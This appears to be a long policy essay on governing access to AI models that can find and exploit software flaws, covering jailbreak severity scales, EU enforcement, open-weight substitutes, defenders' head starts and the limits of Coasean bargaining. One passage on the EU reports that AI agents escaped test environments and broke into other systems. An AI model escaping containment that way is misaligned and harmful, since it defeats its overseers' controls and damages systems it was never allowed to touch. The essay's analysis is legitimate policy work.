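Five senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask what such a process would include (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wanted to know whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk.

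Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started developing a scale that could help with that distinction. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in the Amazon report would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. A simple request to repair some software would probably score high on ease of use. A regulator would still have to decide how to weigh the four scores and what total justifies a restriction.

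Mayer Brown also suggests that once Commerce has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a general export control covering any model with those features. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence. The June 26 letter offered much less certainty, since Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". A hospital that relies on a model to protect its network can't plan ahead if it could lose access without notice.

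### How the European Union's powers differ

The European Union has compulsory powers over AI models and a published procedure for using them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

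The Act lets the Commission ask a developer for documents and, if these are not enough, test the model. It can then ask the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. Before it imposes a fine, it must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU's powers mainly cover how developers behave rather than which customers they serve. The Commission could force an unsafe model off the market, but the Act does not require it to keep a list of approved users or sort them by nationality. The same duties apply to European developers and foreign developers that sell in the EU, so there is less room to single out one company than there was with the letter to Anthropic.

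The Commission has only begun to use these powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's powers. These cases concern developers' own tests, so they provide little evidence of how well the EU would handle a dispute over customers' access.

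The EU's procedure may also be too slow for a serious jailbreak, which can spread online within hours. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, while the Commission had its new powers for four months before it was reportedly ready to open an investigation.

A law could allow fast action and still give the developer a hearing. An emergency order could expire after three days unless an independent reviewer, cleared to see secret evidence, agreed to extend it. If a shutdown cost users $20 million a day, an alarm that the reviewer found to be false would cost them $60 million. A false alarm that lasted 18 days would cost them $360 million. If the danger were real, the reviewer could keep the model offline for as long as necessary.

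## Do limits hold when users can turn to other models?

When the US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, other models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale. A limit on one model prevents only the harm that people could not do with the best model still available to them, so its effect depends on how good that substitute is and how quickly it improves.

The harm a limit prevents is roughly the difference in monthly harm between the limited model and the alternative users can turn to, multiplied by the number of months until other models catch up, minus any extra harm from users who move to models that nobody monitors.

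Suppose attackers would do $10 million of harm a month with a new model and $6 million with the best open-weight one. Keeping them off the new model prevents $4 million of harm a month. If that gap closes steadily over six months, the limit prevents about $12 million in total. But if the limit also drives some customers away from the company's monitored service, the attackers among them may do more harm because nobody is watching. An extra $1 million of harm a month would reduce the total prevented to $6 million, and an extra $2 million a month would reduce it to zero.

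The gap in harm between two models can differ greatly from the gap in their test scores. A model that completes 30 steps of a 32-step attack may do no damage, while a slightly better one could finish the attack and cause harm.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

On general benchmarks, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had a score that a publicly sold Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

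The gap is wider for attacks on computers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) used a different combination of tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

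These averages combine finding flaws with exploiting them, and results on the two differ widely. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 produced no exploit that gave full control in 41 attempts, while the strongest models averaged 20. It did complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of 10 runs.

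In October, the security firm Hacktron ran a harder test, asking five models to adapt a working exploit to a different server. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that two closed models succeeded within seven hours, while three open-weight models failed after more than 18 hours. This was a single task, and other tests show a smaller gap. In simulated break-ins by the testing company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

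A limit on the strongest models does little to stop attackers looking for common flaws, but it probably still stops many who need a difficult exploit. Better software around an open-weight model could narrow its gap with the strongest models. The security company Semgrep's head of technology told SC Media, in *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that such software made more difference than the choice of model in the company's tests of finding flaws.

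AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. General benchmarks are a rough guide to ability in dangerous biology, and they may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

### Why falling costs weaken a limit

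Even if no rival catches up, a limit based on price or computing power weakens as a given ability gets cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, September 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. A 25 per cent tax on it would shrink from $2,500 to about $190 in the first year. A fixed tax of $2,500 would become a much stronger reason to switch to an untaxed model as the task got cheaper.

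Ceilings on computing power have a similar problem. Computing got about 1.5 times cheaper a year between 1940 and 2001, but that rate would explain only a small part of a 13-fold fall in cost. Much of the rest probably comes from models that need less computing for the same result. If the computing needed for an attack fell fivefold in a year, a ceiling that allowed one attack at the start of the year would allow five by the end.

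Costs also fall fastest for new abilities, which are the most likely to be limited. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell by an average of 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reached a given score, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the rate for cyber attacks could differ. But AISI also found a large price difference on cyber tasks. On those that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

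Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear because leading developers' models are also getting cheaper. Lower prices give honest customers less reason to leave a monitored service, but they matter less to an attacker, who may choose an open-weight model because nobody can monitor its use.

### What a substitute does to taxes, tiers and national rules

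Suppose the 990 defenders and 10 attackers in the thousand-user example can also use a free open-weight model, which gives every user 80 per cent of the benefit and lets each attacker do 80 per cent of the harm. In the table, the attackers value the restricted model at $1,000.

| Policy | Total with no substitute | Total with the free substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | −$0.05 million | −$0.05 million |
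| Tax of $5,000 | +$3.71 million | −$0.04 million |
| Check that passes 90% of defenders and 10% of attackers | +$3.96 million | +$0.75 million |
| No access | $0 | −$0.04 million |

When a free substitute is available, even a defender who valued access at $10,000 would pay no more than $2,000 for the better model, so the tax drives everyone to the free one, as a ban would. If the attackers valued the better model at $50,000, they would still pay the tax and would be its only remaining customers. The check still improves on open access, but by only a fifth as much as it did without the substitute.

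An access tier also becomes less appealing as downloadable models improve. A defender may choose to download a model today rather than wait two weeks for approval and accept monitoring. The AI platform Hugging Face, for example, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The people who still apply will tend to be those who need the hardest exploits, so the company has to examine its applicants more carefully.

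A national mandate doesn't bind developers in other countries. The US government can order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one. It could forbid Americans to use the foreign model, but criminals would ignore a ban that hospitals would obey. Foreign developers sometimes limit access themselves. Z.ai, for instance, said it would delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights and give selected security partners access first, but the delay was only two weeks.

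### When a rule encourages developers to publish weights

Regulation can also affect how many substitutes there are. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study how such a rule changes a developer's decision to release its model.

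In one economic model, an AI model's openness runs from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (anyone can download it in full and use it without restriction). The regulator sets an openness threshold and charges a penalty on every AI model below it, which pushes developers towards release. A developer that opens its model gives up some revenue and pays to prepare the release, but it gains reputation and saves on running costs. A second company can then adapt the model more cheaply.

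The developer stays closed unless the penalty is greater than:

θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

Here θ is the openness threshold, δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain from an open one, and c is the running cost. The model's performance is α₀ before the second company adapts it and α₁ after. Revenue equals final performance.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01, and the second company adds nothing. A developer whose model has a performance of 1 will open it if the penalty is above 0.67, but a developer whose model has a performance of 5 will open it only if the penalty is above 3.35. If the penalty is 1, the first developer would therefore open its model, while the second would pay the penalty and keep its stronger model closed.

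Qiu and colleagues warn that developers of strong models may treat penalties as a business expense. The penalty then leaves both the developer and the company that builds on its model worse off, without making the model any more open. If the penalty and threshold are both too high, the developer leaves the market. For a weak model, a moderate penalty can benefit both companies, because the second company improves the opened model enough to raise their joint revenue.

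A uniform penalty would thus lead developers to open weaker models, which users can substitute for stronger ones. Qiu and colleagues assume that openness is generally good and leave out safety risks. A regulator worried about misuse would instead penalize models above the threshold. By the same reasoning, this would mainly deter developers of weaker models from opening them, since developers of the strongest models already earn more by staying closed.

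### What a head start is worth

A delay of a few months can be worth far more than the simple rule suggests, because flaws that defenders repair during the delay stay repaired. Suppose widely used software has 1,000 flaws that a new model could find, and each would lead to $100,000 of harm on average. If defenders repair 150 a month during a six-month head start, they prevent $90 million of harm, compared with the $12 million the simple rule gave for a delay of the same length.

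Firefox is the clearest example of such repairs. Mozilla, its maker, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

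But a repair protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release for six releases. Firefox users get regular updates, but Hacktron notes that some systems stay vulnerable for months or years after a fix is available. If only 30 per cent of users in the example had installed the repairs when attackers caught up, the head start would be worth about $27 million.

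Some evidence suggests that early access helped defenders find more flaws. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, a paper compares 13 companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. It estimates that early access led the Glasswing companies to disclose about 120 per cent more flaws. The increase was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, and the paper does not measure how many attacks they avoided.

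The months after GLM-5.3's release offer a partial test of what the head start achieved. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview without much visible harm, so publishing Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine". After serious vulnerability disclosures surged in October, he largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but doubted that "fine" was the right word.

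The lack of visible harm may mean that people exaggerated the danger, or that defenders repaired the most important flaws in time. Hacktron suggests that open-weight models still can't manage the hardest exploits and that stolen data is hard to turn into money.

Researchers could test the value of the repairs by running GLM-5.3 on the version of Firefox from March 2026 and counting how many of the 423 bugs it finds. The more it finds, the more danger the head start removed, because attackers could have used the model to find the same bugs. Researchers could also check whether victims of later attacks hadn't installed an available repair, or used software that nobody with early access had examined.

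### Defenders who have only the substitute

A head start helps most where defenders have the restricted model. In May 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that users outside the United States would increasingly lose access to the best models. Developers worry about misuse and about rivals who train on their models' answers. They also have too few chips to serve everyone, so each new foreign customer takes computing power from someone else. The US government may also use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks.

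Leicht doesn't expect falling costs to solve this problem. Mythos's abilities will be cheap within a year or so, but the newest model will still be expensive, and Leicht thinks companies and defenders need the best model to keep up with rivals and attackers.

Since then, Anthropic has admitted some foreign partners, so the cut-off is not complete. But a foreign hospital without access may have only the same open-weight model as its attackers. The hospital benefits when a Glasswing partner repairs software they both use, but perhaps nobody with a stronger model will ever examine the programs that only the hospital uses.

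Leicht suggests that allied countries offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access to the best models. A company that broke its contract could be left with a data centre it couldn't power. If the US government tried to cut off access, companies with money at stake would lobby against it. Lobbying might influence a slow policy decision, but not an order that takes effect within hours, as the one on June 12 did.

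## Why is access to dangerous AI unlike a bargain over noise or pollution?

Leicht proposes contracts between companies that have a model and countries that want it. In principle, the people a model might harm could also make deals, by paying its owner to restrict access or by charging for their consent. Neighbours can settle some disputes over noise or smoke this way. This approach mostly fails for dangerous AI, chiefly because nobody can get the agreement of everyone at risk and because some users want to cause harm.

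### Coase's cattle and crops

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three destroy six, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year.

In this example, the law determines who pays for the damage but not how many cattle there are. Suppose the third steer would earn the cattle-raiser $2 and do $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he gives the steer up because he would lose money by keeping it. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, which is more than he would earn by keeping it. If the steer would earn $4, the cattle-raiser keeps it either way, because the damage is only $3 and the farmer would never offer more than that to prevent it.

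Coase also points out that preventing harm to one side harms the other. In an 1879 English case, a doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen and couldn't hear patients' chests over the noise of the machinery. The court ordered the confectioner to stop, which protected the doctor at the confectioner's expense, although the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to accept the noise. Similarly, refusing access to an AI model that finds software flaws protects a hospital from attackers but hurts the defenders who would have used the model, perhaps including the hospital.

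The number of cattle stays the same only if bargaining costs nothing. People actually have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase thought economists overestimated the advantages of regulation, but he accepted that regulation could well work better for smoke, which affects many people at once. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) note that Coase's result strictly covers only two parties, and that it is hard to tell how common real bargains are because nobody records them systematically.

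### A truck that pays for its fumes

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove most of the costs of bargaining. Everyone would have an AI agent that knew their preferences and negotiated for them. A deal that now needs $10,000 of legal work might cost pennies, and such deals could replace many blunt rules.

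In Krier's main example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route and sees a "clean air fee" that residents' agents have set for their street. Suppose 39 of the street's 40 households would accept the fumes for 2 cents each, and the other, where a child has asthma, wants $1.22. The fee is then $2. The truck pays it and drives through if a detour would cost the delivery company $3, but takes the detour if it would cost only $1.

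Both outcomes are better than a simple rule would achieve. A ban on trucks would make the company spend $3 to spare the residents $2 of harm. With no rule, the company would do $2 of harm to save $1. A town council could charge $2, but it would have to know about the child and change the charge when the family moved away. The agents could also drop the fee for a neighbour in labour who needs the fastest route to hospital.

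Easier bargaining could also help weaker parties. A company that wants to increase a factory's emissions can often count on local people not to organise. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' AI agents instantly forming a coalition and naming a joint price. To keep poorer people from losing out, governments could pay for a basic agent for everyone.

Krier doesn't extend this kind of bargaining to catastrophic misuse. In Krier's view, someone who plans to release a pathogen is "not a market participant to be bargained with", and the state must forbid acts that threaten civilisation because nobody can put a price on them. Krier also relies on courts to make the delivery company pay if it breaks its word. So Krier and people who favour strict rules on access mostly disagree about how many uses of AI resemble the truck and how many resemble the pathogen.

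### Consent from everyone at risk

Forty households can each give or refuse permission, but a model that helps people design pathogens puts everyone at risk. Suppose releasing it would give each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, or 8,000 expected deaths. If each person would accept $10 to bear that risk, the developer would owe $80 billion. Agents might collect everyone's answers for a cent each, or $80 million in total. But if anyone can block the release by refusing, it won't happen, because some people would refuse at any price. The developer could instead require only a majority's consent, but then the minority would bear a risk they had rejected.

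People not yet born may also be at risk if the harm is lasting. Krier's agents learn what to ask for from the people they represent, and someone who will be born in 2090 can't yet instruct an agent. A trustee could speak for future generations, but living people would have to appoint the trustee and decide how much those generations' interests count. That is a political decision, even if the trustee can then bargain easily.

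The people at risk also have fewer ways to protect themselves. Coase's farmer could stop planting along the cattle's path, and the doctor could have built a thicker wall. A hospital can likewise repair its software, but people can't escape a pandemic by moving.

### Users who want to do harm

The delivery company gains nothing from the child's asthma, so it will take another route if that is cheaper. A terrorist's goal may be to kill people. A fee for causing deaths will not lead such a terrorist to choose a safer method, and the victims can offer nothing the terrorist wants more.

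Criminals who want money do respond to offers. Suppose a gang would gain $200,000 by locking a hospital's records, an attack that would cost the hospital $2 million. Under a Coasean bargain, the hospital could pay the gang $300,000 not to attack. Both would be better off than if the attack went ahead, but the payment would be a ransom, and it would attract other gangs.

If the gang had to buy the hospital's consent instead, it would need to offer at least $2 million for an attack worth $200,000 to it. An honest business would give up the plan, but a gang that expects to escape punishment attacks without asking. For the largest harms, an attacker could not afford to compensate the victims anyway, and neither could even a rich developer held liable for them.

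### When the harm ends the deal

If the delivery company doesn't pay, residents can sue it or turn its trucks away the next day. Krier hopes most disputes will never get that far, because the companies will have reputations to protect and will put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until both sides have kept their promises. These safeguards work because the street, the bank and the court still exist after somebody breaks a promise.

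An AI disaster might disable the institutions needed to compensate its victims, such as banks. Suppose a developer puts $1 billion in escrow as a guarantee against misuse of its model, and an attacker then uses the model to disable the banking system for months. Victims would struggle to get the money when they most needed it. The developer could pay people in advance, but then it would have no deposit left to lose and less reason to keep its safeguards strong.

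Enforcement is also hard if one side becomes too powerful. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. A company or government that gained overwhelming power from an AI model couldn't credibly promise this either. Krier suggests that public records of deals and automated audits would make broken promises do more harm to whoever broke them. These measures would help only while the powerful side still needed the public's cooperation.

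### Who has the right to begin with?

Before the truck's operator and the residents can bargain, the law must establish whether the operator needs their permission or they have to pay the operator to stay away. Krier regards this as a constitutional choice and would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries. Judges have decided many cases about noise and smoke, but it is much less clear whether people have a right not to bear a one-in-a-million risk from a stranger downloading an AI model, or whether a defender has a right to the best available tool.

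In the cattle example, who holds the right at the start affects only who pays. When the stakes are large compared with what people own, it can also affect the outcome. Suppose releasing a model would put 1,000 poor villagers at risk. Each would want $100 to accept the risk but could afford only $5 to avoid it, and the developer expects to earn $20,000. If the villagers have a right to be safe, the developer would have to pay them $100,000, so it doesn't release the model. If the developer has a right to release, the villagers can offer only $5,000 to stop it, so it goes ahead.

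Krier accepts that wealth affects the outcomes of bargaining, and adds that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Better bargaining can't settle who should have had the right in the first place.

### Why free talk is not enough

Bargains could fail because people hide what they would accept, even if negotiation were free, courts worked perfectly and everyone agreed on the starting rights. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved this for one buyer and one seller.

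Suppose a security company wants to run an AI agent on a network that it shares with a neighbouring business, which has the right to refuse. The work is worth between $0 and $1 million to the company and would cost the neighbour between $0 and $1 million. Every amount is equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. A deal is worthwhile whenever the work is worth more to the company than it would cost the neighbour.

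The company is tempted to understate its value and the neighbour to overstate its cost. Suppose each names a price, and they split the difference if the company's offer is at least as high as the neighbour's demand. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an equilibrium in which a neighbour whose cost is $500,000 would ask for about $583,000 and a company whose value is $600,000 would offer about $483,000, so they would miss a deal worth $100,000.

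In this equilibrium, the two sides make a deal only if value exceeds cost by at least $250,000. No other procedure does better on average if both sides take part willingly and no outsider subsidises them. To calculate the loss, let d be the gap between value and cost in millions of dollars. Positive gaps have a density of 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d).

| Deals that happen | Range of d | Average gain per negotiation |
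|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal | 0 to 1 | 1/6 of $1 million, about $167,000 |
| Deals under the best possible procedure | 1/4 to 1 | 9/64 of $1 million, about $141,000 |

Seven in 16 worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 per cent of the possible gain is lost. Faster or cleverer agents can't recover that loss, because the result holds for every voluntary procedure. An outsider could make all the worthwhile deals happen by subsidising both sides, but this would cost at least $167,000 per negotiation, as much as the deals are worth on average.

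When two parties bargain, the losses are often tolerable. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) finds that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible if an extra dollar can be worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, a possibility that Myerson and Satterthwaite's model excludes. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) shows that starting rights matter too, since co-owners can always pass an asset to whoever values it most if none of them begins with too large a share.

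### Why large groups rarely agree

Hidden preferences are a much greater obstacle to agreement when many people must consent. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove that when a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's consent and people's preferences are independent of one another, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

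Suppose releasing a model would earn the developer $5 for each person affected. Nine in ten people would lose $1 and one in ten would lose $10, but the developer can't tell them apart. With one person affected, an offer of just under $5 works well, because the person accepts if the loss is $1 and refuses if it is $10. With ten people, the chance that all of them accept is 35 per cent. With 100, it is about 1 in 38,000. Yet the release is almost certainly worthwhile, because the average loss is $1.90 per person and the developer earns $5.

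The developer could instead ask people what they would lose and pay each of them that amount. But in a group of a million, one person's answer has almost no effect on whether the deal goes ahead, so everyone claims to lose $10. The claims total $10 million, twice what the developer would earn, so the deal fails even though the true losses are about $1.9 million. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which agreement becomes just as unlikely, although everyone knows from the start that the change is worthwhile.

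Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the result to groups in which people's preferences resemble those of their neighbours. They find that bargaining in a large group either changes almost nothing or stops being voluntary. They cite American oil fields as evidence. Owners generally agreed that running each field as a single operation was more efficient, yet in 1975, more than a century after the first US discovery, as many as 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully under joint operation. Those groups of owners were tiny compared with the number of people a dangerous model could affect.

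When a large group has to bargain, the mistake it makes depends on who holds the right at the start. If everyone has the right to refuse a release, even a very useful model stays unreleased. If developers have the right to release what they like, the people at risk have to raise money to stop a harmful model, and they may fail because each is tempted to leave the paying to others.

Krier proposes bargaining clubs to deal with people who hold out for more. Each homeowner on a street would privately enter a minimum price, and software would make the builder of a new block one offer for the whole group. Krier argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, because every member would get the same payment and a demand that was too high could prevent a deal. But if the payment must satisfy every member, everyone has to receive the highest minimum. If 99 homeowners would accept $1,000 and one wants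 $50,000, the builder would have to pay $5 million to cover total losses of $149,000.

Krier would also charge a fee to people who keep naming extreme prices, or reduce their voting weight. That should help more deals succeed, but only by pressuring people who would rather refuse, which is a mild form of the coercion that Lehrer and Neeman describe. Such pressure may be acceptable in a dispute over an ugly building, but it is harder to justify charging people for putting a high price on their lives.

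### Getting paid not to sell

People who fear a sale may pay the seller not to make it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had little use for these old weapons but feared that other countries would get them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) reports that in 1994 Ukraine got $350 million from the United States towards dismantling nuclear weapons and another $350 million in economic aid. Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

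Jehiel and colleagues model a seller with one item and several possible buyers, each of whom suffers if another gets it. A buyer who refuses to take part still suffers if another buyer gets the item. The seller can therefore charge buyers for protection from the outcome they fear most.

Suppose two rival states would each gain $10 million from a model built for cyber attacks, and each would lose $30 million if the other got it. The seller announces that if both take part, each will pay just under $30 million and neither will get the model. If one stays away, the other can buy the model for about $10 million. Both states take part, and the seller collects nearly $60 million, compared with at most about $40 million from selling the model to one of them.

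Once the model exists, the best outcome is that it stays unsold, because a sale would bring one state $10 million and cost the other $30 million. But each state is almost $30 million worse off than if nobody had built the model. If it cost $20 million to build, the seller profits by nearly $40 million from a model nobody will use, which gives other developers a reason to copy the scheme.

Jehiel and colleagues start with an item that already exists, so they don't analyse the incentive to build a threat in order to be paid. That incentive was weak in Ukraine's case, because Ukraine had inherited its missiles and few other countries could have built similar ones. Many more companies than that can train AI models. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd to get a bigger payment from the farmer, but thought this would not affect the size of the herd after they reached a deal.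 Building a dangerous AI model creates a risk even if a deal follows, because somebody might steal the model before anyone pays.

The buyers also need to know that the seller will keep its promise. Inspectors can watch a country take its missiles apart, but a developer that deletes a model in front of witnesses may have kept a copy.

If the seller doesn't know how much each buyer would gain or how much harm each would do, it may also sell when it shouldn't. In one of the paper's examples, each of two buyers has a gain, and would do the other an amount of harm, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller makes the most money by selling to the buyer with the larger gain, as long as that gain is above 3/4. It therefore sells if that buyer would gain 0.8 and do 0.95 of harm, but refuses if the buyer would gain 0.7 and do 0.1 of harm.

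As with Kang's menu of prices, buyers have no reason to reveal harm that falls on others, so the seller can't base the sale on the actual harm. The seller still charges each buyer at least 3/8, including those with no chance of getting the item.

### What better tools can fix

Cheaper agents solve the problem Krier designed them for, which is the effort and expense of finding people and negotiating with them. But easier negotiation can also cause problems. A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that some effort is a useful signal, and that AI has made it harder to match applicants to jobs by letting them send endless tailored CVs. Similarly, if an agent can complete a thousand applications for access in a minute, the effort of applying no longer deters casual attackers.

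If claims could be verified, people could hide less. To protect privacy, Krier suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The same technique could let a family prove that a doctor has diagnosed their child with asthma, or a security tester prove that they hold a certificate, without giving a name. But it works only for facts that somebody has already checked, so it can't prove how much a person minds a small risk of death, which no document records.

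Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that don't require anyone to reveal private information. Each firm receives or pays:

(a − A) × p(Ω)

Here a is the firm's action, A is the average action across all firms, and p is a price that depends on Ω, an outcome everyone can observe afterwards.

One example is spending on cybersecurity. Suppose firms spend $100,000 each on average, and the price for each dollar above or below that average is 50 cents after a year of serious attacks but 10 cents after a quiet one. A firm that spent $120,000 receives $10,000 after a bad year and $2,000 after a quiet one, while a firm that spent $80,000 pays the same amounts. A firm that privately expects a bad year therefore has a reason to spend more, and needn't tell the regulator why. The payments always add up to zero, and the regulator only has to know how spending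 affects the outcome and how much society values the improvement.

A regulator could use the same formula to reward developers that spend more than average on checking their customers. The price would rise with the amount of misuse discovered that year. For activities that firms overdo, such as an AI arms race, Andrei and Garlappi make the price negative, so firms that invest more than average pay those that invest less.

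The method assumes that each firm is too small to affect the average, which isn't true of the few developers with the most capable models. If there were five, a developer that spent an extra $1 would raise the average by 20 cents, so it would be rewarded for only 80 cents. Somebody must also be able to measure the outcome and collect the payments afterwards, so the method can't work for harm that stays hidden or destroys the payment system. The scheme also isn't a voluntary bargain. Andrei and Garlappi show that all firms would vote for it before they learned their private information, but some might object later.

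| Problem | Cheaper agents | Verifiable claims | Payments tied to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people to negotiate with | Solved | Not solved | Avoided, since nobody negotiates |
| People hide what they would gain or lose | Not solved | Solved for facts that somebody can check | Solved if there are many small firms |
| Future people cannot consent | Not solved | Not solved | Regulator can count their interests in the price |
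| Some users want to do harm | Not solved | Can keep some of them out | Not solved |
| Harm destroys the means of enforcement | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Starting right is disputed | Not solved | Not solved | Avoided, since the regulator sets the terms |

### Where bargaining still works

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's 1972 article *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* helps show which uses of AI people can safely settle through private deals. It describes three ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can infringe the right without permission but must pay an amount set by a court or another public body. Under an inalienability rule, nobody can sell the right.

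Krier's truck falls under a property rule, because it can't enter the street unless its operator pays what the residents ask. Calabresi and Melamed explain that this would not work for car accidents, because drivers would have to negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit. The law instead lets people drive and makes them pay for injuries afterwards. Krier's ban on catastrophic acts is closest to an inalienability rule, since no payment could make such an act legal.

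More than one rule can apply to the same use of a model. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to attack the bank's payment system with an AI model. The test will probably cost the bank $50,000 in lost business but should prevent $400,000 of losses from real attacks. The two companies can agree on the hours, the fee and who pays if the system stays offline too long. They know each other, they can go to court, and the costs fall on them alone, so a property rule, which requires the owner's consent, works well. Anthropic already requires this consent for Red Team Access.

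If the test might also interrupt a supplier's system, the supplier can join the deal. If it might briefly delay payments for thousands of shoppers, nobody can ask them all first, so a liability rule is more practical. But if the security firm wanted to use code that could spread uncontrollably to hospitals and power stations, the bank's consent would not be enough, however much it offered to pay.
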